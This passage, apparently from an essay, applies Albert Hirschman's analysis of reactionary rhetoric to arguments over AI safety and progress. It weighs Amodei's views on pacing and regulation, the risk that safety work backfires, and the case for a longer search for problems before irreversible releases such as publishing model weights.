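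People who want to build AI quickly more often believe that history is on their side. Barnett and colleagues argue that automation is inevitable, telling opponents that resistance is pointless and supporters that they should be glad. Hirschman thought that this kind of argument, like the threat of disaster, appealed to fear and anxiety instead of judgement. Some critics of the AI companies reject it outright. Karpf writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

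The third belief is that safety and progress never conflict. The Bloomberg columnist came close to it from the opposite side, writing that the best way to make AI safe was "to forge ahead" and fix problems along the way, as people had done with the printing press. Safety advocates say something similar when they promise that careful companies will also be the most successful. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. He could be right about commercial advantage, because if all rivals slow down equally, none of them falls behind the others. But patients would wait longer for new cures, and in the same essay he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

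In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that every new technology presents a dilemma between innovation and safety, and that regulation can reduce a product's benefits. He recalled that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had thought detailed safety laws were likely to impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers, so it had supported transparency laws instead. He now thought the dangers were clear enough to justify mandatory tests and a government power to block a model's release.

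Admitting such drawbacks is useful as well as honest. Hirschman warned that people who believe nothing stands in the way of a reform can easily come to feel that nothing should be allowed to. A campaigner who is sure that restrictions on open models have no drawbacks may treat the researchers who rely on those models as enemies. That certainty also makes it harder to see the most plausible way safety work could backfire. Safety research that makes AI more useful, as RLHF did, gives companies more reason to build it, which is what critics complain about.

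### How long to look for a backfire

Hirschman gave reformers an example of how far the search for perverse effects can go. Wisconsin had begun deducting child support from absent parents' wages, and some people wanted a federal law to do the same. Someone then circulated a memo listing ways the plan might backfire. Unmarried fathers might press women to have abortions, take jobs that paid cash, or move to another state under a new identity. In The American Prospect, Hirschman agreed that reformers should consider such reactions in advance, but pointed out that imagining one is little evidence of how often it will happen.

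Hirschman took his rule from elementary economics. Reformers should stop searching for a policy's perverse effects when the likely benefit of searching further no longer justifies the effort. Some dangers appear only once a policy is in place, and a reformer busy with imaginary ones may be slow to notice them. Nobody can foresee every remedy either. He therefore thought that relentless searching for perverse effects could itself have a perverse effect.

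An alignment researcher could write a memo like Wisconsin's about almost any project, warning that the results might help a company sell chatbots, impress an investor, or give a rival an idea. If such a list were enough to stop a project, very little alignment research would go ahead, and some of the research lost would have made AI safer. The researcher has to judge how likely and how large each effect would be, and eventually decide whether to proceed.

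Hirschman's confidence in later remedies is weaker for acts that nobody can undo, so the search for ways they could go wrong should go on longer. Anthropic can drop its 14-day waiting period after one model if the wait does no good, but a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Another month spent looking for problems before publication may be a small burden compared with a harmful release that cannot be reversed.
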